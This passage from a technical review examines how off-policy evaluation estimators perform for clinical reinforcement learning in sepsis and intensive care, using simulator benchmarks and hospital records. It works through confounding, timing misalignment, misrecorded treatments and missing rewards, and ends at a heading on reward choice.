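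Evaluating a policy close to the clinicians' behaviour reduces the variance of the estimate and limits extrapolation, but it does not remove confounding. If doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look worse in ways that the records omit, a policy of giving less can appear to save lives. In the single-decision case, mixing that policy with the clinicians' behaviour, with weight λ on the policy, multiplies the false gain by λ, just as it would a real one. If confounding accounts for all of the apparent benefit at λ = 1, it also does so at λ = 0.1, where the narrower interval makes the false benefit look more certain.

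## Tests on simulated patients whose true outcomes are known

With simulated patients, researchers can check an estimate against a policy's true outcomes, whereas with a policy known to be poor they know only roughly what the estimate should be. They treat the simulated patients by one policy, save the results as if they were hospital records, and use an estimator to predict from those records how a second policy would do. Then they run the second policy in the simulator and compare its outcomes with the prediction.

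Few learned policies have been tested even on simulated patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on existing data. Forty-five relied entirely on historical records, two used a simulated environment, and three tested their policies prospectively on people.

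### Ranking 96 policies for simulated sepsis

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested which estimator is best at picking a good policy from many candidates. Their simulator describes a patient by diabetes status, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level. At each step, a policy turns each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, which gives eight possible treatment combinations. Patients go home once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and they die if three or more vital signs are abnormal. Survival scores +1 and death −1.

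They generated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for evaluation, choosing every treatment at random. They learned 96 policies from the training patients, using networks of different sizes, two learning rates and between one and 32 rounds of training. Since they had the simulator's transition probabilities, they could calculate each policy's true value exactly. They repeated the experiment ten times.

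The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column converts this into the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order, assuming the values are roughly normally distributed. Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

| Score used to rank the policies | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
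|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 | 86% |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.74 | 77% |
| Model of the patient dynamics | 0.66 | 74% |
| Weighted doubly robust, built on FQE | 0.64 | 73% |
| The learning algorithm's own Q-values | under 0.3 | under 60% |

The learning algorithm's own value estimates perform poorly because it tends to select treatments whose value it overestimates, whereas FQE makes new estimates using data from separate patients. In stroke records, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that the algorithms' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's.

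An estimator could rank policies well even when its value estimates were inaccurate. The dynamics model scored almost every policy near zero but still ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly. WIS scores ranged over nearly the whole scale from −1 to 1, even for policies whose true value was above zero. But they separated policies with positive true values from those with negative ones fairly well, which accounts for much of the 0.74.

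The correlations also depend on how much the candidate policies differ. After one round of training, a network has learned only the immediate reward, which is zero until the patient leaves or dies, so some of the 96 policies were probably very poor. Suppose an estimator's scores have an ordinary correlation of 0.9 with the policies' true values. If those true values were only a third as spread out and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.57. A hospital choosing between two carefully developed policies is closer to the second case.

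Tang and Wiens also measured regret, the true value lost by choosing the policy an estimator scored highest instead of the best one. FQE and WIS had the lowest regret. The doubly robust estimator's regret sometimes exceeded 0.5, a quarter of the full scale. But with every estimator, at least one of the five top-scoring policies was nearly as good as the best, so even a crude estimator could produce a useful shortlist.

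FQE takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate series of regressions for each policy. With 20 rounds for each of 96 policies, that is 1,920 network fits, whereas WIS needs only one model of the behaviour policy. Tang and Wiens therefore propose scoring all candidates with WIS and applying FQE only to the best 24, which reduces the number of fits to 480. Regret was similar to or lower than with FQE alone, perhaps because if FQE overestimated a policy's value, the policy still had to score well under WIS. With only 500 evaluation patients, the shortlist became unreliable and the advantage disappeared.

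Random treatment gives FQE many examples of every treatment option, but hospital records do not. In a further test, a nearly optimal policy treated the evaluation patients, choosing at random only 10% of the time. Regret generally rose slightly, and the two-stage method still matched or beat FQE. This is somewhat reassuring, though the candidate policies were still trained on data from randomly treated patients.

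### Checking the value as well as the order

In *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) measured how far estimates fell from the evaluated policy's true value in two simulators. The first was a version of the same sepsis simulator with stays of at most five steps, where the true value was −0.268. The second was ICU-Sepsis, which has 716 states and 25 treatments and which its developers fitted to MIMIC-III. The true value there was 0.833. The root-mean-square error in the table combines average error with variation between repeated trials.

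| Estimator | Sepsis simulator: average error | Root-mean-square error | ICU-Sepsis: average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | +0.039 | 2.14 | +0.032 | 0.412 |
| WIS | +0.105 | 0.291 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| FQE | not reported | not reported | −0.322 | 0.323 |
| Doubly robust | not reported | not reported | −0.286 | 0.351 |
| WIS with state weights | +0.012 | 0.057 | +0.004 | 0.027 |

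On the sepsis simulator, ordinary importance sampling's typical error was larger than the range of possible values, and WIS's typical error was larger than the size of the value it was estimating. The errors were this large even though the short stays should have made importance sampling easy, there were 5,000 patients, and the behaviour policy chose the best treatment at least 70% of the time.

In ICU-Sepsis, FQE estimated the policy's value at about 0.51 on average, which was 0.32 too low. The standard deviation between trials was only 0.018, so repeating the analysis on new patients would have given nearly the same wrong answer. WIS was about six times as accurate. These results do not contradict Tang and Wiens's rankings, because if the error were the same for every policy, their order would not change. But Xie and colleagues evaluated only one policy in each simulator, and used one implementation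 of FQE, so their results cannot show whether the error is shared or whether FQE generally underestimates.

The most accurate method is a form of the state weighting described earlier, and it benefits from simulators with few and complete states. Two methods that learn such weights with neural networks did much worse. One of them, GenDICE, failed to converge in 18 of 50 trials in the sepsis simulator and 14 of 50 in ICU-Sepsis. Both methods assume a process that continues indefinitely, unlike a hospital stay.

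*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) tested five estimators on invented diseases whose true state is hidden and whose different states can produce the same symptoms. The records came from a simulated randomised trial of 16 treatments, which assigned treatment without using the hidden state, so there was no unmeasured confounding. For each of eight diseases, the estimators had 131,072 test patients, about 45 times as many as the largest real trial of this kind had enrolled.

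The estimators worked well for policies that resembled the one that generated the records. Three of the five had a root-mean-square error of only 2.3 for a policy that imitated it. For CQL, the learning method with the best results, the errors ranged from 10.7 with WIS to 106.4 with a simple regression (not FQE). CQL's true return on one of the diseases was 79.4, and the imitating policy's was 24.4. Errors also differed between policies of similar quality. A policy from another method, IQL, had a true return of 76.5 on that disease, but its WIS error across the diseases was 35.0, so WIS could easily rank IQL and CQL in the wrong order.

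The large errors therefore occurred with policies that departed from the recorded treatment, including those that improved on the simulated standard of care. Researchers most need estimates for these policies. Hargrave and colleagues expect evaluation to be even harder with real patients.

### Errors in the clinicians' estimated probabilities

In a simulator the behaviour policy can be known exactly, so researchers can test how errors in estimating it affect the evaluation. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, using a navigation task with five possible moves and 15 steps. They estimated the probability of each move from the moves recorded at similar positions, and varied the accuracy by changing how many similar positions and how much data they used. An average error of 0.06 in these probabilities could change the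 WIS estimate by more than 50%.

Such errors multiply over the steps, and the same absolute error distorts the weight far more when a treatment is rare. Estimating a true probability of 0.5 as 0.44 at every step makes a 15-step weight 6.8 times too large, while estimating 0.2 as 0.14 makes it about 211 times too large.

The 50% figure compares two estimates, one using estimated treatment probabilities and one using the true ones. It does not measure error against the policy's true value, and the estimate using estimated probabilities could even be the more accurate one. Suppose clinicians treat similar patients with probability 0.5, but by chance 60 of 100 were treated. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, ordinary importance sampling with the true probability gives each treated patient a weight of 2, so the 60 count as 120. With the observed frequency of 0.6, they count as 100, the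 correct number. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) proves that estimated probabilities can reduce error in this way in large samples. In small samples with long horizons, they can add substantial bias, and the bound on that bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sepsis records are closer to this case than to the large-sample one.

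Raghu and colleagues also tested models of clinicians' behaviour on sepsis records. They compared each model's probabilities with the treatments given to similar patients in a held-out set, and measured the share of probability on the wrong treatments. For a neural network, this share was 21% among patients with SOFA scores of 0 to 4 and 43% among those with scores of 14 or more. A nearest-neighbour model did better, at 13% and 20%, though the comparison favours it somewhat because the reference probabilities also came from nearest neighbours. Both models were less accurate for the sickest patients, which is worrying because these patients' deaths weigh heavily in any estimate of survival.

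In a further experiment, Raghu and colleagues divided real patients' records in two, treated the clinicians' behaviour in the first half as the policy to evaluate, and estimated its value from the second. They checked the estimate against the average return in the first half, which approximates the policy's true value. With a random division, the mean squared error of a form of WIS was 2.48 using the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 using the neural network.

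The doubly robust estimator had an error of about 2 with either model, while the learned value function alone had an error of 0.18, so the importance weights made a good prediction worse. In a second division, one half contained only patients who never received vasopressors. The nearest-neighbour model again did better with WIS, but this check is less reliable because such patients are usually less ill.

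### When the records change the timing

Frost and colleagues used simulation to study a problem that arises when data preparation groups patient records into fixed time steps. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies, and changed it so that insulin decisions came at irregular intervals. A trained policy stood in for a competent clinician and generated the records. They then trained policies on the original records and on versions grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps, and tested all the policies in the simulator with irregular timing.

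Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician. FQE did not reveal this. On the grouped records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those the policies achieved. On the original records, its predictions for the two reinforcement learning methods, IQL and CQL, were reasonably accurate.

This probably happens because the policy and the estimator learned from the same distorted data. If grouping makes a dose appear to precede the glucose reading that prompted it, the policy may learn to exploit a false effect, which FQE then counts as a benefit. Holding out some patients would not help, because their records have the same distortion. Frost and colleagues caution that their simulator may exaggerate the damage, because it uses a simple model of patients and sets the intervals at random, whereas doctors return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating.

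### A 2026 benchmark for policies

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides newer simulated patients with sepsis or acute low blood pressure, whose condition changes continuously between decisions. Wang, Kawano and colleagues fitted the simulators to clinical data. They trained policies on fixed sets of simulated trajectories, then ran them on ten held-out simulated patients with sepsis.

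The average final SOFA score was 5.16 under the behaviour policy that produced the trajectories. It was 9.34 under a policy learned from all the training patients with DQN, a standard deep learning method, and 7.06 under guarded CQL, which penalises choices that the data do not support well. Lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L 100% of the time under the behaviour policy, 79% under DQN and 90% under guarded CQL. The behaviour policy was unusually hard to beat because it had been trained on each patient's own simulator, but learning from its good records still did not ensure an equally good policy.

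*MedGym* tests policies, not estimators, so these results do not show whether off-policy evaluation would have predicted the poor performance. Researchers could find out by applying FQE or WIS to the same trajectories and comparing the estimates with the simulated outcomes.

### What carries over to hospital records

Researchers already rely on simulator results when they choose an estimator for real patients. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a data set of insulin treatment in intensive care, uses FQE and cites Tang and Wiens among its reasons. FQE is a sensible default for ranking, but a correlation of 0.89 in their simulator is weak evidence of how accurate its value estimates are for insulin. The simulator had complete states, noiseless measurements, no missing data and a reward the researchers defined themselves. The behaviour policy had to be estimated, but this was easy because it gave each of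 eight treatments the same probability.

Failures in a simulator tend to transfer to hospital data better than successes do. Estimators that fail in *EpiCare*, with 131,072 patients and no confounding, are unlikely to work on a smaller set of hospital records. But some failures come from the design of the test. With eight treatments chosen at random, only two or three of 10,000 patients would receive the treatments a deterministic policy chooses for four steps in a row. At the 70% agreement of the earlier example, about 2,400 would. Random treatment therefore puts importance sampling at a disadvantage, and the gap between FQE and WIS could be quite different in a hospital.

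Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, argue that FQE can rank policies correctly even when its value estimates are biased, because the errors tend to cancel when two policies are compared. That is plausible when both policies depart from clinical practice in similar ways. But extrapolation errors are likely to grow with distance from the data, so the cancellation is least dependable when one policy departs much further from practice than the other. If FQE overestimates survival by 14 percentage points for the first policy and 10 for the second, it will rank the first higher even if its true survival is 2 points lower.

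*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that even doubly robust methods remain limited by the recorded state and behaviour policy. In the simulators of Tang and Wiens and of *EpiCare*, the treating policy never acted on unrecorded signs of illness, but a doctor at the bedside may do so many times a day.

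## Confounding, timing errors and missing data in hospital records

When doctors choose treatments based on signs that nobody records, a helpful drug can look harmful in the data. The table shows 1,000 invented patients with sepsis, some of whom received a vasopressor.

| | Moderately ill | Severely ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 8 of 100 died (8%) | 120 of 300 died (40%) | 128 of 400 died (32%) |
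| No vasopressor | 50 of 500 died (10%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 100 of 600 died (17%) |

At each level of severity, patients on the drug died less often. But doctors gave it mainly to the severely ill, so overall the patients on the drug died almost twice as often as the rest.

If the state includes severity, importance sampling gives each moderately ill patient on the drug a weight of 6 and each severely ill one a weight of 1.33. It estimates that 20.8% would die if everyone received the drug, and 26% if nobody did. Without severity in the state, every patient on the drug has a weight of 2.5, and the two estimates become 32% and 17%. FQE then predicts death from treatment alone, so it makes the same error, as does a doubly robust estimator. With 100 times as many patients, the standard error of the 32% estimate would fall from 2.3 points to 0.2, but it would still be 11 points too high.

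Severity also changes during a stay, partly because of treatment. Blood pressure at hour 4 depends on the fluid a patient has already received, and it influences whether the doctor starts a vasopressor. An ordinary regression that adjusts for this pressure removes part of the fluid's effect, while one that ignores it leaves the estimate of the vasopressor's effect confounded. Importance sampling and FQE avoid this problem by handling each decision separately, provided the records contain the information the doctor reacted to.

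*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 studies of treatments that change over a stay, 20 of which used reinforcement learning. Sixteen studies estimated an effect twice, first adjusting only for the patients' initial condition and then also for later changes, and the two estimates often differed substantially. Of the 60 studies, 35% did not mention the assumption that the data include all confounders, and 68% did not mention support.

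### Unrecorded causes over many decisions

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe the strength of hidden confounding with a single number, Γ. Consider two patients with the same recorded history *h* who differ in something only the doctor can see, *u* for one and *u*′ for the other. Γ limits how much the odds of receiving treatment *a* rather than *a*′ can differ between them:

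$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u')}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the opening example, the odds of receiving a vasopressor were 3 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 5 for moderately ill patients, so Γ would be 15 if the records left out severity.

Much smaller values do serious damage when the same hidden factor influences every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half of the patients will do well whatever happens, and at each step doctors are slightly more likely to treat them than the others. To evaluate a policy of always treating, weighted importance sampling keeps only the patients who received treatment at every step. After *T* steps, good outcomes outnumber bad ones in that group by Γ<sup>*T*/2</sup> to 1. If a good outcome means survival, true survival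 is 50% under any policy, but even with unlimited data the estimates for always treating would be:

| Steps | Estimated survival, Γ = 1.2 | Estimated survival, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 59% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |
| 13 | 77% | 99% |
| 20 | 86% | 99.9% |

At a Γ of 1.2, doctors treat 52% of the patients who will survive and 48% of the others at each step, a difference that would be hard to notice on a ward. After 13 steps, always treating appears to save 77% of patients and never treating 23%. FQE would be only two percentage points off if its state left out past treatments. If the state includes them, as a full summary of the history should, FQE has the same error as weighted importance sampling. The example is extreme because the hidden factor completely determines the outcome, but it shows how quickly a slight bias can accumulate.

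Because the general problem is so hard, Namkoong and colleagues calculate bounds for an easier case, in which the hidden factor affects only one known decision. A crude lower bound divides every positive return by Γ. For a tighter one, they estimate how badly the patients who did not receive the policy's treatment could have done on it, given Γ. They do this with a regression that weights errors Γ times as heavily when the outcome falls below the prediction.

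The difference is large even for a single decision. Suppose doctors treated half of the patients, 80% of the treated survived, and the policy would treat everyone. The bounds on survival are then:

| Γ | Crude bounds | Tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 67% to 96% | 78% to 81% |
| 2 | 40% to 100% | 73% to 84% |
| 5 | 16% to 100% | 62% to 88% |

Even the narrowest of these intervals is about three percentage points wide, more than the two-point improvement in survival that researchers might hope to find in a trial. If the crude bound allowed for a Γ of 1.2 at all 13 decisions of an average stay, it would run from 7% to 100%.

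The tighter bounds can still settle a comparison between policies that differ greatly. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients and compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. They made the first decision depend on a hidden factor, with a true Γ of 5. The tighter bounds separated the policies up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, and the crude bounds only up to 1.75. At the true level of confounding, therefore, only the tighter bounds could confirm that antibiotics were better.

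Hidden factors could plausibly affect mainly the first antibiotic decision, since a patient may arrive with an undiagnosed heart condition and the team may follow a protocol afterwards. This is much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust at the bedside throughout the stay. Later work considers hidden factors that can act at every step. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for processes that continue indefinitely and demonstrates them on an artificial grid. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) studies processes in which the behaviour policy uses both recorded and hidden parts of the state, while the evaluated policy uses only the recorded part. All such bounds require an assumption about how strong the confounding could be. Hospital records do not contain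 this information, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who make the decisions.

### Vasopressors withdrawn for comfort care

One hidden confounder is a switch to comfort care, when doctors stop life-sustaining treatment. The records show a falling vasopressor dose followed by death, but not why the dose fell.

Stopping vasopressors for comfort care can bias an estimator and a learning algorithm in opposite directions. Suppose 100 severely ill patients are off vasopressors at some step, 40 of them because of comfort care. If all 40 die, along with half of the other 60, mortality without the drug appears to be 70%, although it is 50% for patients still receiving full treatment. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) would therefore exaggerate the benefit of continuing the drug. An algorithm that imitates doctors may instead learn to give less of it as patients get sicker.

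*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* looked for the second problem in two models trained on MIMIC-III. One, MedDT, imitates clinicians and takes earlier doses as an input. The other, HCT-RL, does not use earlier doses as an input, and its training gives less weight to common treatment choices. FQE gave MedDT the slightly higher value, 65.29 against 63.43. The researchers then altered the patients' measurements and recorded how each model's recommendations changed, in three tests they call audits:

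| What the researchers changed | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Added random noise to creatinine, a kidney measure | Recommendations moved by 0.060 on average | Recommendations moved by 0.032 on average |
| Raised lactate through 15 levels | Treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Treatment rose steadily, by about 10% |
| Lowered blood pressure, with and without a rising heart rate and lactate | Almost the same vasopressor response in both cases | Steeper vasopressor increase when all three worsened |

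The researchers repeated the last audit on MIMIC-IV and found that MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three measurements worsened than when only blood pressure did. FQE had therefore given the higher score to the model whose dosing looked more dangerous. A model that imitates doctors can score well because it reproduces their treatment decisions, including those that had nothing to do with helping the patient recover.

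The evidence that comfort care caused the pattern is weaker. Without labels for comfort care, the researchers had to infer the cause from the doses. The lactate audit combined fluids and vasopressors into one measure of treatment, so some of MedDT's 15% fall could reflect less fluid, which is not necessarily a mistake. Raising lactate without changing anything else may also create patients unlike any in the data. HCT-RL's training put extra emphasis on doses above zero, which could have helped it pass even if it had not overcome the confounding. The researchers acknowledge that passing the audits shows agreement with treatment guidelines, not better survival.

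### Treatments paired with the wrong measurements

Timing errors can produce similar distortions even when the records contain everything the doctor saw. Suppose a time step runs from 8:00 to noon. A patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00, the doctor starts norepinephrine at 9:30, and the pressure recovers by 11:00. If the state averages measurements over those four hours, it includes the drug's effect. The average pressure may look nearly normal, as if the doctor had given norepinephrine to a stable patient.

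Tang, Yao and colleagues studied this misalignment in *Off by a beat* (2026). According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, it affects more than 80% of the existing literature and leads to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states. That is a large change in the policy, but we can't infer from it how much the policy's estimated value would change. The proposed remedy is to shift the data so that each treatment follows the state from the preceding step.

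The shift keeps later measurements out of the state but introduces another error. The 9:30 dose now appears to be a response to measurements from before 8:00, when blood pressure was normal. The fall at 9:00 becomes part of the next state, as though norepinephrine had caused it. Frost and colleagues found such reversals among MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell within the same step, grouping reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, and longer steps made the problem worse. The exact percentage may not apply to sepsis, but doctors also adjust norepinephrine much more often than every four hours.

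Such grouping also caused FQE to rank learned policies above a simulated clinician they did not beat in their simulated diabetes trial. Filling in the data at ten-minute intervals instead made FQE reasonably accurate. Policies trained on the filled-in data still did worse than those trained on the original timing, perhaps because they were trained as if each dose could be corrected ten minutes later. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real intervals and using a method that takes their length into account. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 resampled the data and only one explicitly modelled irregular intervals.

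### How the step size changes the ranking

Sun and Tang tested the effect of step size on sepsis records, using the shifted alignment and the same 18,377 stays throughout. They trained policies on steps of one, two, four and eight hours, then scored each policy on test data at all four step sizes. When the training and test step sizes differed, they converted the doses, for example by repeating a four-hour recommendation in each of the four hours. The table gives the percentage of patients who would survive, estimated with a form of weighted importance sampling. The clinicians' figure is 94.09%.

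| Policy trained on | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour steps | 95.82 | 93.48 | 94.87 | 94.12 |
| 2-hour steps | 96.26 | 95.16 | 94.87 | 94.13 |
| 4-hour steps | 97.58 | 91.35 | 94.92 | 92.66 |
| 8-hour steps | 93.33 | 91.80 | 94.37 | 94.06 |
| Effective sample size (Kish) | 26 to 50 | 45 to 81 | 144 to 163 | 306 to 341 |

The policy trained on four-hour steps, the usual choice in sepsis research, ranks first on one-hour and four-hour data and last on two-hour and eight-hour data. Its estimated survival varies from 3.5 points above the clinicians' to 2.7 points below. Some of this is probably noise, since the intervals are wide and the one-hour estimate has an effective sample size of 26. Sun and Tang also selected a separate policy for each cell of the table, so the four entries in a row may describe different policies.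 Even so, a study that used only one step size could have ranked the four-hour policy first or last, depending on the size it used.

FQE does not resolve the disagreement, because it gives all four policies equal values, 95.30 on four-hour data and 96.66 on eight-hour data. Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable overall.

Long steps make the estimate more precise because they leave fewer decisions per stay, but they combine all the doses a doctor chose over eight hours into one decision. The last row of the table could therefore mislead a reader into preferring long steps.

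### What a summary of the patient must preserve

Shortening the time step may not be enough, and a long step may be harmless. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives the exact condition for a single decision. Data preparation merges patients whose histories look the same in the final data. A policy's value remains identifiable if and only if the ratio π<sub>e</sub>/π<sub>b</sub> for each treatment is the same for all patients within each merged group.

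For example, suppose a group of patients all have the same average blood pressure, but it is falling in half of them and rising in the other half. Doctors gave norepinephrine to half of the patients with falling pressure and half of those with rising pressure, and half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survived. The policy would treat every patient whose pressure is falling and nobody whose pressure is rising, so its ratio for norepinephrine is 2 for patients with falling pressure and 0 for those with rising pressure. If the drug saves all patients with falling pressure and kills all those with rising pressure, everyone survives under the policy. If the effects are the other way round, everyone dies. When the data include only the average pressure, the records are identical in both cases, so it would be impossible to distinguish them however many patients were added.

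The difference between two policies' values can sometimes be estimated even when neither value can. If both policies give the same treatment to patients who cannot be told apart in the data, the unknown part of each value is the same and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of grouping data into time intervals on 6,590 records from HeartSteps, a study of physical activity. They used a rule that depends on whether someone took fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. Five-minute totals typically left this unclear for 6.6% of the records, and 30-minute totals for 48.9%. Adding back only the 40-minute total resolved every case. Similarly, for a sepsis policy that reacts to brief falls in blood pressure, keeping the lowest reading and the time of each dose could help more than halving the time interval.

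### Treatments recorded wrongly

The recorded treatment may also differ from what the patient received. A nurse may chart a dose late, a clerk may enter the wrong code, or a doctor's order may not match what staff gave. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 70% to 80%, half of the patients receive it, and staff record it wrongly for a random 10% of patients in each group. The recorded groups would then show survival rates of 71% and 79%, so the benefit would appear to be eight percentage points instead of ten. Errors that depend on how sick the patient is could make the benefit look too large or too small.

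Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, propose an estimator called LURE for choices between two treatments, such as fluid or no fluid. It combines the recorded treatment with the reward and the patient's next state to estimate the probability of each true treatment, then uses those probabilities as weights in the evaluation. To work, this requires several assumptions:

- The record must be more informative than a guess.
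- The true treatment must affect both the reward and the next state.
- Once the current state and true treatment are known, the recorded treatment, the reward and the next state must be independent of one another.

The third assumption is doubtful in intensive care. If hidden severity affects both the reward and the next state, the method may misclassify less ill patients as treated. It can correct some recording errors, but researchers still need to measure confounders.

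In simulations, Bian and colleagues recorded between 5% and 30% of treatments wrongly. LURE's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 98% of the time, while the standard estimators were biased. They then applied it to 500 MIMIC-III stays with complete data for 20 steps. The reward was the SOFA score, so lower values are better. Because they discounted by 0.9 per step, dividing each value by ten gives roughly an average score:

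| Policy | Standard doubly robust estimate | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.29 | 62.10 |
| Give fluid when SOFA is 3 or more | 66.91 | 65.92 |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 | 68.63 |

The ranking is the same, but the gap between always giving fluid and never giving it grows from 0.9 to 6.5, and LURE's intervals for the two policies no longer overlap. Nobody knows which treatments staff recorded wrongly in these stays, so the larger gap could correct for those errors or could result from the added assumptions.

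### Rewards missing for reasons linked to the outcome

Staff are more likely to repeat a blood test when they are worried about a patient, so missing results come disproportionately from patients who are doing well. Suppose half of the patients improve (reward +1) and half get worse (reward −1). If staff retest 40% of those who improve and 80% of those who get worse, the recorded rewards average −0.33, although the true average is zero. A policy that would often treat patients like these would look worse than it is, and adding more patients to the data would not remove this bias.

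*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the patient's next state to fill in missing rewards. Among patients with recorded rewards, the method learns a function of the state, treatment and next state whose average equals the true reward at every level of that reward. It applies this function wherever the reward is missing, then runs FQE on the completed data.

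This requires the next state to be independent of whether staff recorded the reward, given the state, treatment and reward. The next state must also contain enough information to distinguish the possible rewards, and every reward must have some chance of being recorded. The error guarantee is useful for long stays only if the policy's treatment probabilities move closer to the clinicians' over time, and those of a deterministic policy may not.

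The test on real records used 13,943 MIMIC-III patients with ten steps each. The reward was the fall in SOFA score from one step to the next, and the researchers removed 20% to 80% of the rewards. At every level of missingness, their estimate was closer than competing estimates to the one FQE gave with all the rewards. But the patient's state included the SOFA score. If that score was updated at each step, subtracting the next state's score from the current one would recover the missing reward exactly. That would make the test much easier than the real problem, because a missing blood test in a hospital usually leaves a gap in both the reward and the next state. The benchmark was also an FQE estimate, so any bias from confounding would remain in it.

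### Which faults researchers can detect

Timing errors are the easiest to find, because the original records usually include the time of each measurement and dose. Researchers can count how often a treatment falls in the same step as the reading that prompted it, and repeat the evaluation with different step sizes. They can also check whether a particular policy meets Lee and colleagues' condition by comparing treatment ratios before and after merging the data, though they have to estimate the clinicians' treatment probabilities first.

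Missing rewards are easy to count, but determining whether they were better or worse than the recorded ones requires an assumption like that of Wei and colleagues, or follow-up measurements for some of the patients. Impossible doses stand out, but finding a wrong dose that is plausible requires comparing the chart with another source, such as the infusion pump's log. To identify comfort care, doctors could read the notes of patients whose vasopressor was stopped shortly before death, though the notes may not always explain why it was stopped.

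Analysts cannot reliably detect unmeasured confounding from the data. It does not even affect the usual check, which is whether an estimator reproduces the clinicians' own results. In the opening example, the estimates without severity are 32% mortality with the drug and 17% without it, which wrongly implies that the drug kills patients. Yet averaging them in the proportions the doctors used gives 22.8%, exactly the mortality in the records.

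## Experiments that change the reward on the same patient data

Changing the reward can change both the policy an algorithm learns and the score any given policy receives. Researchers can isolate the effect on scoring by scoring one fixed policy under several rewards. They can isolate the effect on learning by training policies on different rewards, then comparing the treatments those policies recommend or scoring them all under one reward. Most published experiments change the reward for training and scoring together, but some report enough detail for a reader to separate the two effects.

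### Ten policies under three rewards

Luo and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, on MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. They used three rewards: ±100 for survival or death in hospital, the SOFA reward and the NEWS2 reward. Five of their ten policies ignore the patient's condition. One never treats, one always gives the highest doses, one picks between those two options at random, one picks any of the 25 treatment combinations with equal probability, and one picks each combination as often as clinicians used it overall. A sixth policy imitates clinicians. The other four come from the reinforcement learning methods DQN, CQL, IQL and BCQ, the last three of which are designed to avoid treatments that are rare in the data.

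They assessed each policy with nine metrics: four versions of weighted importance sampling (WIS), a doubly robust (DR) estimate, and four measures of agreement with the clinicians' treatments. Across 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds, they ran 17,550 evaluations.

The most successful method depended on the reward. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy ranked first on a metric. DQN ranked first most often under the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did under the survival reward. Under the SOFA reward, imitation ranked first more often than any of the reinforcement learning methods. The SOFA result partly reflects the choice of metrics, because imitation learns to maximise agreement with clinicians and ranked first on all four measures of that agreement.

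The table gives the basic WIS estimates for the whole test set. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Survival reward | SOFA reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (observed average) | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| Never treat | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Always give the highest doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Nothing or the highest doses, at random | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
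| Any combination, equal probability | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Any combination, at clinicians' overall frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Nine of the ten policies score higher than the clinicians under the survival and SOFA rewards, but only five do under NEWS2. Random dosing scores higher than the clinicians under all three. The policy that chooses each dose as often as clinicians do overall, regardless of the patient, scores highest under SOFA and NEWS2.

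### The same patient under different rewards

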